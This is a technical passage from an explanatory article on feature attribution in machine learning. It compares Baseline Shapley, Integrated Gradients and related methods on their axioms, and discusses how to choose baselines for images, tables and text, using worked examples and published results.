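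This rule doesn't disprove the theorem for Baseline Shapley, since it violates both completeness and demand monotonicity. The gap is also easier to close than it was for Integrated Gradients. If a feature at its baseline value gets zero credit, then feature i's credit starts at zero as we raise the feature from its baseline of zero to its input value. When the cost function is nondecreasing, demand monotonicity ensures that this credit never falls, so it can't end up negative.

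For polynomials, the other axioms already give zero credit to a feature whose value is the same in the baseline and the input. Suppose x₁ is 0 in both, and the function is x₁·x₂. If we rescale x₁ by doubling all its values, it is still 0 in both, but the function must become ½x₁·x₂ to give the same outputs. Scale invariance requires feature 1's credit to stay the same and linearity requires it to halve, so the credit must be zero. The same argument works for every term that contains x₁, and the dummy axiom gives feature 1 zero credit for the other terms.

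Other smooth functions need either a continuity condition or the added axiom of non-decreasing positivity, which the repaired theorem for Integrated Gradients uses. The continuity condition may be among the technical conditions that Sundararajan and Najmi don't spell out.

The cost-sharing theorem also assumes smooth functions, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, leave the extension to neural networks for future work. The theorem for Integrated Gradients is therefore better supported for the networks people usually want to explain.

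### Three ways to share a cost

Friedman and Moulin compare the cost-sharing forms of Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients with a third method, serial cost sharing. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, designed it for people who share one technology and demand different amounts of the same output. With two users, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the cost if both users had the smaller demand. Each pays half of it.
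2. The user with the larger demand also pays all of the remaining cost.

Suppose the cost is the cube of total demand and the demands are 5 and 1, so the total cost is 6³ = 216. Serial cost sharing first splits what the cost would be if both demands were 1, which is 2³ = 8, so each user pays 4. The user with the larger demand also pays the remaining 208, for a total of 212. The shares are (212, 4), compared with (180, 36) for Integrated Gradients and (170, 46) for Baseline Shapley.

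The method protects small users when costs rise steeply. If the larger demand grew from 5 to 100, the smaller user would still pay 4, whereas its share would rise from 36 to 10,201 under Integrated Gradients and from 46 to 15,151 under Baseline Shapley.

Serial cost sharing is also a path method. Both demands rise at the same speed until the smaller one is met, and then the larger one rises alone. Raising a feature's demand only adds a stretch to the path, so the method satisfies demand monotonicity. But "the same speed" depends on the units. For x₁·x₂ at (3, 1), with x₂ in kilograms, the method attributes 2.5 to feature 1 and 0.5 to feature 2. Measuring x₂ in grams would shift almost the whole output of 3 to feature 2, because feature 1 would then reach its final value first.

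*Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) matches each method to a way of rationing a scarce good. Suppose one person claims 3 units and another claims 1, but only 1 unit is available. Proportional rationing, which corresponds to Integrated Gradients, gives them ¾ and ¼. Uniform rationing, which corresponds to serial cost sharing, gives everyone the same amount up to their claim, so each gets ½. Random priority, which corresponds to Baseline Shapley, serves people in random order, so each gets the whole unit half of the time, an average of ½. These shares equal the three methods' attributions in the running example, where only the first unit of evidence raises the output.

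Friedman and Moulin compare the methods on four axioms. Two are scale invariance and demand monotonicity. The other two, proportionality (which they call average cost pricing) and an upper bound on each user's share, apply when all the demands are for the same good.

| Method | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Proportionality | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | yes | yes | no | no |
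| Integrated Gradients | yes | no | yes | no |
| Serial cost sharing | no | yes | no | yes |

They prove that no other combination of two or more of these axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy. So no method that satisfies additivity and dummy can have three of the four properties, or combine proportionality with demand monotonicity. Therefore, no path or average of paths can produce a rule with the main advantages of both Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients. Such a rule would have to give up additivity or dummy.

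A small ReLU network shows the conflict directly. For non-negative features, let

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − 1).

This function never falls as x₁ rises, because whenever the second term grows, the first grows just as fast. Suppose x₂ is fixed at 1 and the baseline is zero. At x₁ = 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The first term depends only on the sum of the features, so proportionality gives feature 1 a credit of 0.5. At x₁ = 3, the first term is 3, and feature 1 gets ¾ of it, or 2.25. The second term is 2 and depends only on x₁, so by dummy and completeness feature 1 gets all of it. By linearity, feature 1's credit for f is 2.25 − 2 = 0.25. Its credit falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as x₁ rises, so any rule that satisfies proportionality, linearity, dummy and completeness must violate demand monotonicity.

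### Which axiom suits which application?

No rule with additivity and dummy satisfies both axioms, so the choice depends on what the attribution is for. Demand monotonicity matters most when people compare attributions across inputs, as a bank does when it follows a customer over time. In the lending example, an applicant who raised her income and got a larger loan would learn that income no longer contributed anything. Sundararajan and Najmi, discussing another Shapley method, warn that such a result may make people think a higher value hurts the score when it doesn't. A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that income no longer limits the loan, and that an explanation should report this.

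Researchers argue for Baseline Shapley most often in finance. In *Explaining Risks*, Chen (2025) prefers it for high-stakes uses because it preserves axioms better than other versions of the Shapley value. In Chen's credit-scoring examples, more late payments raise the probability of default, so their attribution should be positive, and payments more than three months late should get a larger attribution than the same number of shorter delays. These requirements are sensible, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also satisfies them, so they give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

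Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo recommend Baseline Shapley on practical grounds, because it needs only a model's outputs and so can explain the decision trees that banks often use. A tree's output jumps at certain thresholds and is flat in between, so Integrated Gradients, which needs slopes, can't explain it.

Simulations by Feng and colleagues also suggest the choice may not matter much for models with few features. They generated 10,000 data points from an additive function of five features and from a function of eight features with several kinds of interaction, fitted a ReLU network to each, and compared the two rules at 100 points. The rules agree exactly on the additive function but not on the network fitted to it, because the network isn't perfectly additive. The differences were small for that network and larger for some of the interacting features in the other, but Feng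 and colleagues conclude they were not excessive overall.

Another reason to prefer Baseline Shapley is that some features have no natural scale. Suppose a model multiplies the price per square metre by the area of a square plot, and an engineer replaces the area with the length of a side. The function changes from x₁·x₂ to x₁·x₂², but every prediction stays the same. With values of 1 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients changes its attributions from (½, ½) to (⅓, ⅔), while Baseline Shapley keeps them at (½, ½). Schut and colleagues note that Yves Sprumont used this broader kind of invariance to rescaling, called ordinality, in 1998 to characterise the cost-sharing form of Baseline Shapley. For income, which analysts often record as a logarithm, ordinality may matter more than either of the deciding axioms.

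Proportionality is the better guide when features are amounts of the same thing and someone wants to divide a single output among them. Demand monotonicity helps little there because nobody is comparing two inputs. Pixels are the usual example, and Feng and colleagues call proportionality desirable in computer vision. Sundararajan and Najmi add that the axiom forces a gradual move from baseline to input. A gradual move runs the network on dimmed copies of the picture, while Baseline Shapley runs it on less realistic pictures in which some pixels keep their original brightness and others are black.

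### Between the two rules

Schut and colleagues tested this argument for images with a family of rules that runs from Baseline Shapley to Integrated Gradients. Their method, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, puts the features in a random order and divides them into groups of m. It moves one group at a time from baseline to input, using Integrated Gradients within each group, and averages the attributions over all orders. With m = 1 this is Baseline Shapley, and with all features in one group it is Integrated Gradients. The earlier construction linking the two rules divided each feature's move into small steps, whereas this one moves several whole features together.

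They prove that every member of the family satisfies eight axioms: completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, implementation invariance, sensitivity(a), affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. These axioms therefore cannot distinguish Baseline Shapley from Integrated Gradients.

The rules between Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients can violate both of the axioms that decide between those two, proportionality and demand monotonicity. Add a third, unused feature to the running example and set m = 2. In a third of the orders, features 1 and 2 move together and get (¾, ¼). In the rest they move separately and get (½, ½) on average. The overall attributions are (7/12, 5/12), so proportionality fails. For the lender's minimum with the same unused feature, income's credit falls from 0.6 to about 0.33 as the income limit rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so demand monotonicity fails too.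 Under these rules, adding a feature the model ignores can also change how the other features share the credit, which doesn't happen under Baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients.

The reason for using the family is speed. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each sampled order in Baseline Shapley takes about 150,000 runs of the network. The sampled version of the new method (MMBS) with eight groups needs eight gradient calculations per order. Its results are still close to Baseline Shapley's, probably because two given pixels land in the same group in only about an eighth of the orders.

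Schut and colleagues compared the methods on a small network for clothing images (Fashion MNIST) and on two larger networks for ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer. Their deletion score measures the average output as they reset pixels to a baseline, starting with those with the highest attributions. A lower score is better.

| | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
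| Seconds per order, Baseline Shapley | 0.333 | 696 | 6,064 |
| Seconds per order, MMBS with 8 groups | 0.014 | 0.228 | 0.279 |
| Deletion score, MMBS | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Deletion score, Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Deletion score, random ranking | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

On ResNet50, MMBS is about 3,000 times as fast per order as Baseline Shapley but still slower than Integrated Gradients. At these speeds, MMBS would take about four minutes to run the 1,024 orders used for each picture, while Integrated Gradients with 256 gradients would take about five seconds. Because the orders are sampled, the attributions satisfy completeness, symmetry and sensitivity(a) only on average.

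On Fashion MNIST, sampling 10,000 orders with eight or more groups gave almost the same attributions as a long run of Baseline Shapley. Moving all pixels together, which amounts to Integrated Gradients, gave a relative error above 1.1, which is worse than the error of 1 that a map of zeros would give. The two rules therefore differ far more on images than in Feng and colleagues' simulations. For the ImageNet networks, a long run of Baseline Shapley was too slow to use as a reference, so there is weaker evidence that MMBS approximates it there.

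MMBS had the best average deletion score on all three networks, although Guided Integrated Gradients came close on the Vision Transformer (0.024) when averaged over noisy copies of the picture. This is evidence against preferring Integrated Gradients for images, but deletion scores have problems, and this test favours MMBS. It resets some pixels to the baseline and leaves the others unchanged, which produces the same kind of mixed picture that Baseline Shapley uses to calculate attributions.

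MMBS's advantage also depends on using the same baseline for the attribution and the test. Schut and colleagues tried five baselines on ResNet50: black, white, zero (roughly the average colour), random noise and a blurred copy of the image. MMBS beat Integrated Gradients in all five cases where the baselines matched, but Integrated Gradients did better in 8 of the 20 cases where the baselines differed. With a black baseline for the attribution and a white one for the test, Integrated Gradients scored 0.080 and MMBS 0.183.

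## Which baseline should stand for an absent feature?

The axioms constrain how a rule divides f(x) − f(x′), but they do not specify the baseline x′. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley satisfy completeness whether the baseline is a black image, a white image or an unrelated photograph. Changing the baseline changes only the amount to be divided and each feature's share.

In a linear model, feature i gets wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), its weight times its difference from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets nothing, however large its weight. Both rules also give such a feature nothing in nonlinear models. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore never get credit. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show a photograph of a killer whale in which Integrated Gradients doesn't highlight the black parts of the animal.

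The baseline also changes the answer in the running example, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (3, 1):

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Change | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.36, 0.14) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.43, 0.07) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

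With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the sum of the features rises from 0.5 to 4 and reaches the cap of 1 after one seventh of the path. Feature 1 changes by 2.5 and feature 2 by 1 over the whole path, so Integrated Gradients attributes 2.5/7 to feature 1 and 1/7 to feature 2. Under Baseline Shapley, each feature gets 0.25, because changing either one alone from its baseline value to its input value raises the output by the full 0.5.

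At the baseline (2, 0), the output has already reached the cap, so there is no change in output to divide and both rules give zeros. The gradient at (3, 1) also gives zeros, so a rule designed to handle saturation doesn't help if the baseline is itself saturated.

### Zero is not neutral

Zero is a common default baseline, but its meaning depends on how the data is encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 (black) to 0 (white). They then adjusted the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. If a unit computes w·x + b and the shift is m, its new bias is b − w·m. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

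With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the two networks different heat maps. Zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so under the second encoding the digit's white strokes get no credit and the black background gets all of it. When Kindermans and colleagues instead set the baseline to the lowest pixel value in the data, the baseline was black in both encodings and the heat maps were identical.

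Integrated Gradients satisfies affine scale invariance, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because Sundararajan and Najmi define the axiom so that the baseline shifts along with the input. If someone shifts the data and leaves the baseline at zero, they are comparing the digit with a different picture, and no axiom requires the attributions to stay the same.

In another experiment, Kindermans and colleagues shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. The lowest pixel value is a single number, so after this shift it no longer means black everywhere. The checkerboard then appeared in the Integrated Gradients heat maps for every baseline they tried. They count this as a failure of the method. But adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would restore the original attributions exactly, so the fault lies in how they chose the baseline.

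A baseline that uses each feature's mean or minimum in the data moves with any such shift. Many engineers standardise their features to have a mean of 0, which makes the zero baseline the same as the average baseline.

### What each baseline assumes

A zero baseline is easiest to justify when zero means nothing is present. Sundararajan and colleagues argue, for example, that a black image contains no objects. They also recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. If it is, the attributions add up to roughly f(x), so one can read them as dividing up the output without considering the baseline.

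This check is necessary for that reading, but it isn't enough. As the same paper points out, someone could make a slight, carefully calculated change to a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the altered microscope. The baseline should therefore also contain no signal of its own. Random noise and a black image meet this condition equally well, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that a black baseline may show edges more cleanly.

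In tabular data, zero is often a meaningful value. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient with a level of 0 would be in mortal danger, but blood sugar would get no credit for the prediction if the baseline were also zero. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, raise a similar problem for yes-or-no features coded as 1 and 0. With a zero baseline, a "no" never gets any credit, so the attribution could never show that a loan applicant's lack of a guarantor counted against her.

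Sturmfels and colleagues accept that a baseline is supposed to work this way, since an absent feature shouldn't get credit. But the same value has to represent both "absent" and "present, and black". Several other baselines are designed to avoid this problem, each based on its own assumption about absence.

An average baseline assumes that a feature we know nothing about has its typical value. This suits the question of how an applicant differs from the average applicant. But her income gets no credit if it is exactly average, even when a lower income would have led the bank to refuse her. The average may also match no real applicant. For example, it may include 0.4 of a guarantor.

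The most distant baseline avoids a single-colour baseline's blindness to its own colour. Sturmfels and colleagues set each pixel as far as possible from its actual value, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the brightness range. This baseline is a crude negative of the picture, and it contains so much information about the original that it hardly represents absence. It can also give similar pixels opposite baselines. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.49 gets a white baseline and a pixel at 0.51 gets a black one, so in a linear model that weights them equally, their credits would have opposite signs.

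Using a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline assumes that information consists of detail. Blurring changes very little in smooth areas such as a clear sky, so those pixels get little credit even if the network relies on the sky's colour, while edges and textures get more.

Random noise doesn't favour any colour or texture, but some of the random pixels will happen to match the picture and get no credit, which leaves speckles in the heat map that change with every draw. The usual remedy is to average over many draws, which the next section covers. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried a baseline made by adding noise to the picture itself, but if the noise is slight, the object may still be easy to recognise. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, note that networks trained on altered pictures can be as confident about a blurred or slightly noisy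 baseline as about the original. There is then little or no difference in output to divide among the pixels, as with the baseline (2, 0).

Choi and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to photographs that they had brightened, blurred or made noisy. Each baseline did badly on pictures that resembled it. With a black baseline, the method missed dark parts of objects, such as the hull of a boat. With a blurred baseline, it found no meaningful features in blurred photographs, and with a noisy one it gave neighbouring pixels of the same object very different credit. We would expect these failures from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, but the evidence is a selection of pictures and doesn't show how often such failures happen.

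### Tests on images and tables

Two early studies compared these baselines by experiment. Sturmfels and colleagues tested them on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4, an image classifier, had classified correctly. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions, either replacing them with average values or blurring them, and measured how quickly the score for the correct label fell.

Uniform noise and samples from the training data did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would do better in a test that replaced pixels with noise, but did not try it. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each heat map. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because photographers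 tend to put the object in the middle.

Sturmfels and colleagues also show why it is risky to choose a baseline by looking at the heat maps. They altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the label, and trained a network that relied on that corner. A simple edge detector, which did not use the network, produced maps that matched human expectations better than the correct maps did. The article does not name a best baseline.

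Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on tabular data in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They used five data sets with 11 to 561 features, covering movement sensors, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. They combined six baselines with four attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and KernelSHAP. For each combination, they replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that also works when one class is rare.

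No baseline was consistently best. A constant, a blurred copy, Gaussian noise around the input and samples from the training data all gave competitive results on average. Uniform noise and the most distant data point often did no better than a random ranking. On the fraud data, all baselines performed equally well.

Uniform noise did well on photographs and badly on tables. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform values may fall outside the range of realistic data and so produce uninformative attributions. This can't be the whole explanation, since random noise looks nothing like a photograph either. The models also differed. Haug and colleagues used small networks with one hidden layer so that masking a feature would have a visible effect. Blurring is harder to justify for tables, where the order of the columns is arbitrary, so a feature has no natural neighbours. Haug and colleagues averaged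 the blurred baseline over 1,000 random column orders, and it performed almost identically to a constant baseline.

Both studies are small by current standards and used older models. Their main result has held up in later work, including 2026 tests by Schut and colleagues in which changing the baseline could change the ranking of two attribution rules. How well a baseline works depends on the data, the model and how the test removes features.

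### Baselines on the decision threshold

When a model's output leads to a decision, people usually want to know why the output fell on one side of the threshold. Izzo and colleagues therefore choose a baseline whose output is neutral, meaning that the user decides one way above it and the other way below it. For a classifier that returns a probability, the neutral output is often 0.5. The near-zero check instead requires an output near 0, which for such a classifier is a confident "no".

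Many inputs have a neutral output. In the running example, (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−2.5, 3) all give 0.5, and with the last as the baseline, Integrated Gradients would give attributions of (0.79, −0.29). To choose among such inputs, Izzo and colleagues require the baseline to be equally typical in every feature. They set each feature that raises the output to the same percentile p of its values in the data, and each feature that lowers it to the percentile 100 − p. As p rises from 0 to 100, the output of a single-layer network rises continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so some p gives the neutral output.

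A simple lending model shows how much the choice matters even among baselines on the threshold. Suppose a bank computes a score of 10 times an applicant's income in thousands plus 5 times her age, and approves scores of at least 500. An applicant aged 25 with an income of 30,000 scores 425, so the bank refuses her. Because the model is linear, all the rules under discussion give the same attributions once the baseline is fixed.

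| Baseline | Income (thousands), age | Change in score | Income's credit | Age's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 425 | 300 | 125 |
| Average applicant | 40, 45 | −200 | −100 | −100 |
| Threshold, equal percentiles | 32, 36 | −75 | −20 | −55 |
| Threshold, same age | 37.5, 25 | −75 | −75 | 0 |
| Threshold, same income | 30, 40 | −75 | 0 | −75 |
| Threshold, nearest point | 36, 28 | −75 | −60 | −15 |

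With a zero baseline, both credits are positive, which doesn't help someone who wants to know why the bank refused her. The third row assumes that 32,000 and 36 are both at the 35th percentile of the bank's data. All four baselines on the threshold give the same shortfall of 75 points, but the share attributed to income ranges from none to all of it.

For networks with several layers, Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a small single-layer network and work backwards from the output. This produces many baselines, and the computation needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

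They tested the method on 100 synthetic data sets with five independent features each, and on data about credit card defaults with 23 features. The neutral baseline was the only one for which the network's confidence fell steadily to zero on all the data as they removed features. This result follows largely from the baseline's definition, since a network that returns 0.5 there is undecided. In a more independent test, they replaced each example's most important features with averages and retrained the network to see how much worse it became. Using samples from the data as baselines worked best on the synthetic sets, and the neutral baseline worked best on the credit card data. They had to cut the credit card data from 29,351 records to a few hundred for this test.

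The fourth row of the table gives an applicant advice she can act on. She can't change her age, so the baseline keeps it fixed and shows how much more income she would have needed. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) review an earlier method of this kind in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. It explains a refused loan by finding what the customer should change while treating age as a constraint. They object that a person has to choose the constraints, which limits how widely the method applies. But that choice is part of the question, and stating it openly is better than leaving it to a default.

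The drawback of holding a feature fixed is that the explanation leaves out its effect. Age gets zero credit in the fourth row because it equals its baseline value, even though the model uses it. An auditor looking for age discrimination needs the fifth row, which shows that the bank would have approved a 40-year-old with the same income. A bank that published only explanations with age held fixed would hide the effect of age.

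Morasso and colleagues propose a general rule instead. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, lie within the range of realistic data, and be the closest such point to the input. They want the closest point because the straight line from a more distant one may cross the boundary several times, and gradients from the extra crossings then affect the attributions. To find suitable points, their method works as follows:

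1. Start at a data point and run the network on it.
2. Pick a random example from the class the network currently considers less likely, and move towards it. The step is larger the further the predicted probability is from 0.5.
3. Repeat until the probability is close enough to 0.5. The result is one point on the boundary.
4. Collect many such points and use the one closest to the input as the baseline.

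They tested this on four synthetic data sets, the largest of which had 2,500 simulated brain images with 53 informative pixels out of 5,290. On the two sets with only two features, the points matched the boundary that an exact method found. Integrated Gradients gave only positive attributions for the predicted class when the baseline was the closest boundary point, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones.

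Morasso and colleagues regard the positive signs as an advantage, but in a linear model they follow from the choice of baseline alone. The shortest path to the boundary runs along the model's weight vector, so the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ is proportional to wᵢ, and the credit wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is proportional to wᵢ². Since squares are never negative, all the credits have the same sign. The credits depend on the model's weights and the applicant's total shortfall, but not otherwise on her feature values. Everyone who falls 75 points short gets −60 for income and −15 for age, whether she is 25 or 60.

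The closest point also depends on units. Measuring age in months would change the weight of age to 5/12 per month and the credits to about −74.9 and −0.1. Integrated Gradients satisfies affine scale invariance for any given baseline, but choosing the baseline by distance loses this property. Percentiles avoid this problem because they don't change with the units.

### Baselines computed from the model

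Some researchers use an algorithm to find a baseline that suits the particular model. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) learns a value for each feature by minimising a loss, and different starting points led to nearly the same values. On handwritten digits, the paper used a decision tree whose structure gives the true Shapley values, and its learned baselines produced estimates closer to them than the other baselines did. But such a tree fixes in advance what counts as absent, which is unknown for an ordinary network.

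Choi and colleagues look for a baseline by making the network partly forget the picture. Their method, UNI, has three steps:

1. Change the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on this picture. The result is a second network that is less sure of the label.
2. Look for a small change to the picture that makes the original network respond as the second network does to the unchanged picture.
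3. Use the changed picture as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

The change is meant to remove whatever the network relied on, without assuming that dark or smooth regions are unimportant. Choi and colleagues tested it on six image classifiers. When they inserted pixels into an empty picture in order of attribution, ResNet-18's average confidence was 0.64 with UNI and 0.26 with ordinary Integrated Gradients. For a vision transformer, the scores were 0.71 and 0.32.

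A second test measured how well the attributions of random groups of pixels matched the effect of removing them. UNI did best on most of the networks, but the correlations were low for every method, between 0.05 and 0.18. The paper also reports that UNI's heat maps changed less when an attacker slightly altered the pictures. In both tables of these results, each method has the same numbers for ResNet-18 as for the Swin transformer, which suggests a copying error.

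A more basic worry about UNI is that its baseline is a copy of the input, slightly altered to lower the network's confidence. It closely resembles the altered microscope that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about in 2017. Choi and colleagues reply that their method visibly erases or covers important features, and that confidence rises steadily along the path from baseline to input. A steady rise is desirable, but it doesn't prove that the baseline contains no signal.

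Computing the baseline from the model can also violate the axioms. Linearity can fail because the sum of two models will usually get a different baseline from either model alone. UNI can violate implementation invariance too, because one step of forgetting can change two equivalent networks in different ways.

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) define absence by the network's output instead of its input. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method plans a gradual route from the actual prediction to this uniform one, then changes the image step by step so that the network's predictions roughly follow the route. Like other path methods, it adds up gradients along the way to compute the attributions.

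The route is the shortest one in Fisher–Rao geometry, which statisticians use for probabilities. Taking the square root of each probability turns a prediction into a point on a sphere, where the route is an arc. With two classes, for example, the halfway point between a 90% prediction and a 50% one is about 72%, instead of the ordinary average of 70%.

The reference can also express a contrast. To explain why the network classified an image as a wolf rather than a dog, one could choose a reference in which wolf and dog are equally likely and each is more likely than any other class. Martino and Tschiatschek mention this option but use only the uniform reference in their experiments.

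Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. Its clearest advantage was on a score that measures how closely the size of the attributions matches the gain in confidence as pixels are added. FRInGe had the highest average score on five of the six classifiers. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for Integrated Gradients and 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients, which uses a path of blurred copies of the image. Blur Integrated Gradients came first on the simpler insertion and deletion tests, but they note that those tests also used blurring. When they altered the input slightly, FRInGe's attributions were more stable than those of Integrated Gradients on only two of the six classifiers.

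FRInGe still leaves some choice of input baseline. Many pictures produce a uniform prediction, and the one the method reaches depends on its step sizes and on a setting that favours smooth pictures. Sometimes it stops before the prediction is uniform, and completeness then holds, up to rounding error, for the picture it reached. That picture is the real baseline, so anyone using the method should look at it and check the model's prediction for it.

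### Absent words

Text needs a different kind of baseline, because no word means "nothing". A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a token and then into a list of numbers called an embedding. There are four common ways to represent an absent word:

- **Deletion** removes the word and closes the gap. The result is ordinary text, but the other words change position and the sentence may become ungrammatical or change its meaning.
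- **A mask token** is a placeholder used to train some models to guess missing words. It keeps the other words in place, but it invites the model to fill the gap, and a model trained without it has no reason to treat it as a gap.
- **A padding token** fills up short texts so that a batch has equal length. Models normally ignore padding, so a padding token that the model does process in the middle of a sentence may be unfamiliar.
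- **A zero embedding** replaces the word's list of numbers with zeros. It gives Integrated Gradients a straight path to follow, but it doesn't correspond to any word.

The choice of baseline affects the credit a word receives even in a two-word phrase. Suppose a model gives "not good" a sentiment score of −1 and "good" a score of 1. If we delete "not", the score rises by 2, so leave-one-out gives "not" a credit of −2. If we instead replace "not" with a mask token, the score may rise only to 0.6, because the masked word could have been "not". The credit for "not" is then −1.6. The credits differ because deletion compares the phrase with a shorter one, while masking compares it with a phrase whose first word is unknown.

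Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero embedding as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the all-zero embedding represents a complete lack of importance. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they call for, they found sensible trigger phrases, such as "how many" for numbers. They also found that the network wrongly associated the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions. For a translation system, they set every embedding in the baseline to zero except those of the sentence's start and end markers. The method then attributed the German word "morgen" mostly to "morning".

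These examples show that the zero embedding can give plausible results, but the paper doesn't compare it with the other three options. The argument about short embeddings also depends on the network's design. Some networks rescale each embedding to a standard length before using it. Halving an embedding then doesn't change the rescaled result, so most of the change in output along the straight path from zero may occur in a tiny stretch near zero. Integrated Gradients needs many closely spaced points there to be accurate. Even for the 2017 translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps, compared with the 20 to 300 they usually found sufficient.

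## Should absent features be filled in from data?

One can fill in absent features with values from real data instead of a single baseline. One method takes these values from any case in the data, and another takes them only from cases that match the input on the features that are present. The two methods give the same attributions when features are independent, but can give very different ones when features are correlated.

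### Averaging over many baselines

The marginal value function keeps the features in S at their input values and takes the others from a randomly chosen case X′:

v(S) = E[f(x_S; X′_{N∖S})]

Here E means the average over all cases. This is Baseline Shapley's value function averaged over many baselines, so the resulting attributions are averages of Baseline Shapley attributions. It is also called the interventional value function because it describes what happens when someone overwrites some of the model's inputs and leaves the rest alone. Averaging Integrated Gradients over baselines in the same way gives Expected Gradients.

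For example, suppose the data for min(1, x₁ + x₂) consists of the four baselines from the previous section, (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (2, 0), in equal numbers. The average output is 0.5 and the output at (3, 1) is 1, so the attributions divide a difference of 0.5. The marginal Shapley attributions are (0.25, 0.25), and Expected Gradients gives (0.38, 0.12).

According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Erion and colleagues (2021) recommended training images as baselines because all-black and all-white images are unlike the training data. However, the straight line between two photographs passes through blends of the two, which are also unlike the training data.

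Averaging attributions over baselines drawn from the data only partly solves the problem that features get no credit when they match the baseline. Suppose f = x² and x = 0, with data at −1 and 1. With the mean of 0 as the baseline, x gets no credit, but averaging over the two data points as baselines gives it −1. In a linear model, averaging gives the same result as using the mean as the baseline. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the marginal attribution as wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its mean, so a feature at its mean still gets no credit.

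Credits from different baselines can also cancel out. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the input has x = 2. In the function √x + y, x gets a credit of about 0.03. The function x + y rises faster with x over this whole range, but x gets a credit of 0 because the baseline 1 contributes +1 and the baseline 3 contributes −1. With any single baseline, x would get at least as much credit in the steeper function, in absolute value.

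The user still has to choose which cases to average over. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that if the baselines are drawn only from older men, the attributions explain why one older man's predicted risk of death differs from that of other older men.

### Axioms for a distribution of baselines

"A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method" extends the axioms to methods that use a distribution of baselines. Dummy, linearity, implementation invariance and affine scale invariance carry over directly. Four others need new wording:

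- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X′)].
- **Sensitivity(a).** If the baselines differ from the input only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ E[f(X′)], then feature i gets non-zero credit.
- **Symmetry.** If f treats features i and j alike, xᵢ = xⱼ, and swapping the two features leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged, then they get equal credit.
- **Non-decreasing positivity.** If f never falls on the way from any of the baselines to the input, then no attribution is negative.

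Expected Gradients satisfies all of these, although this is a weaker result than the uniqueness theorems for a single baseline.

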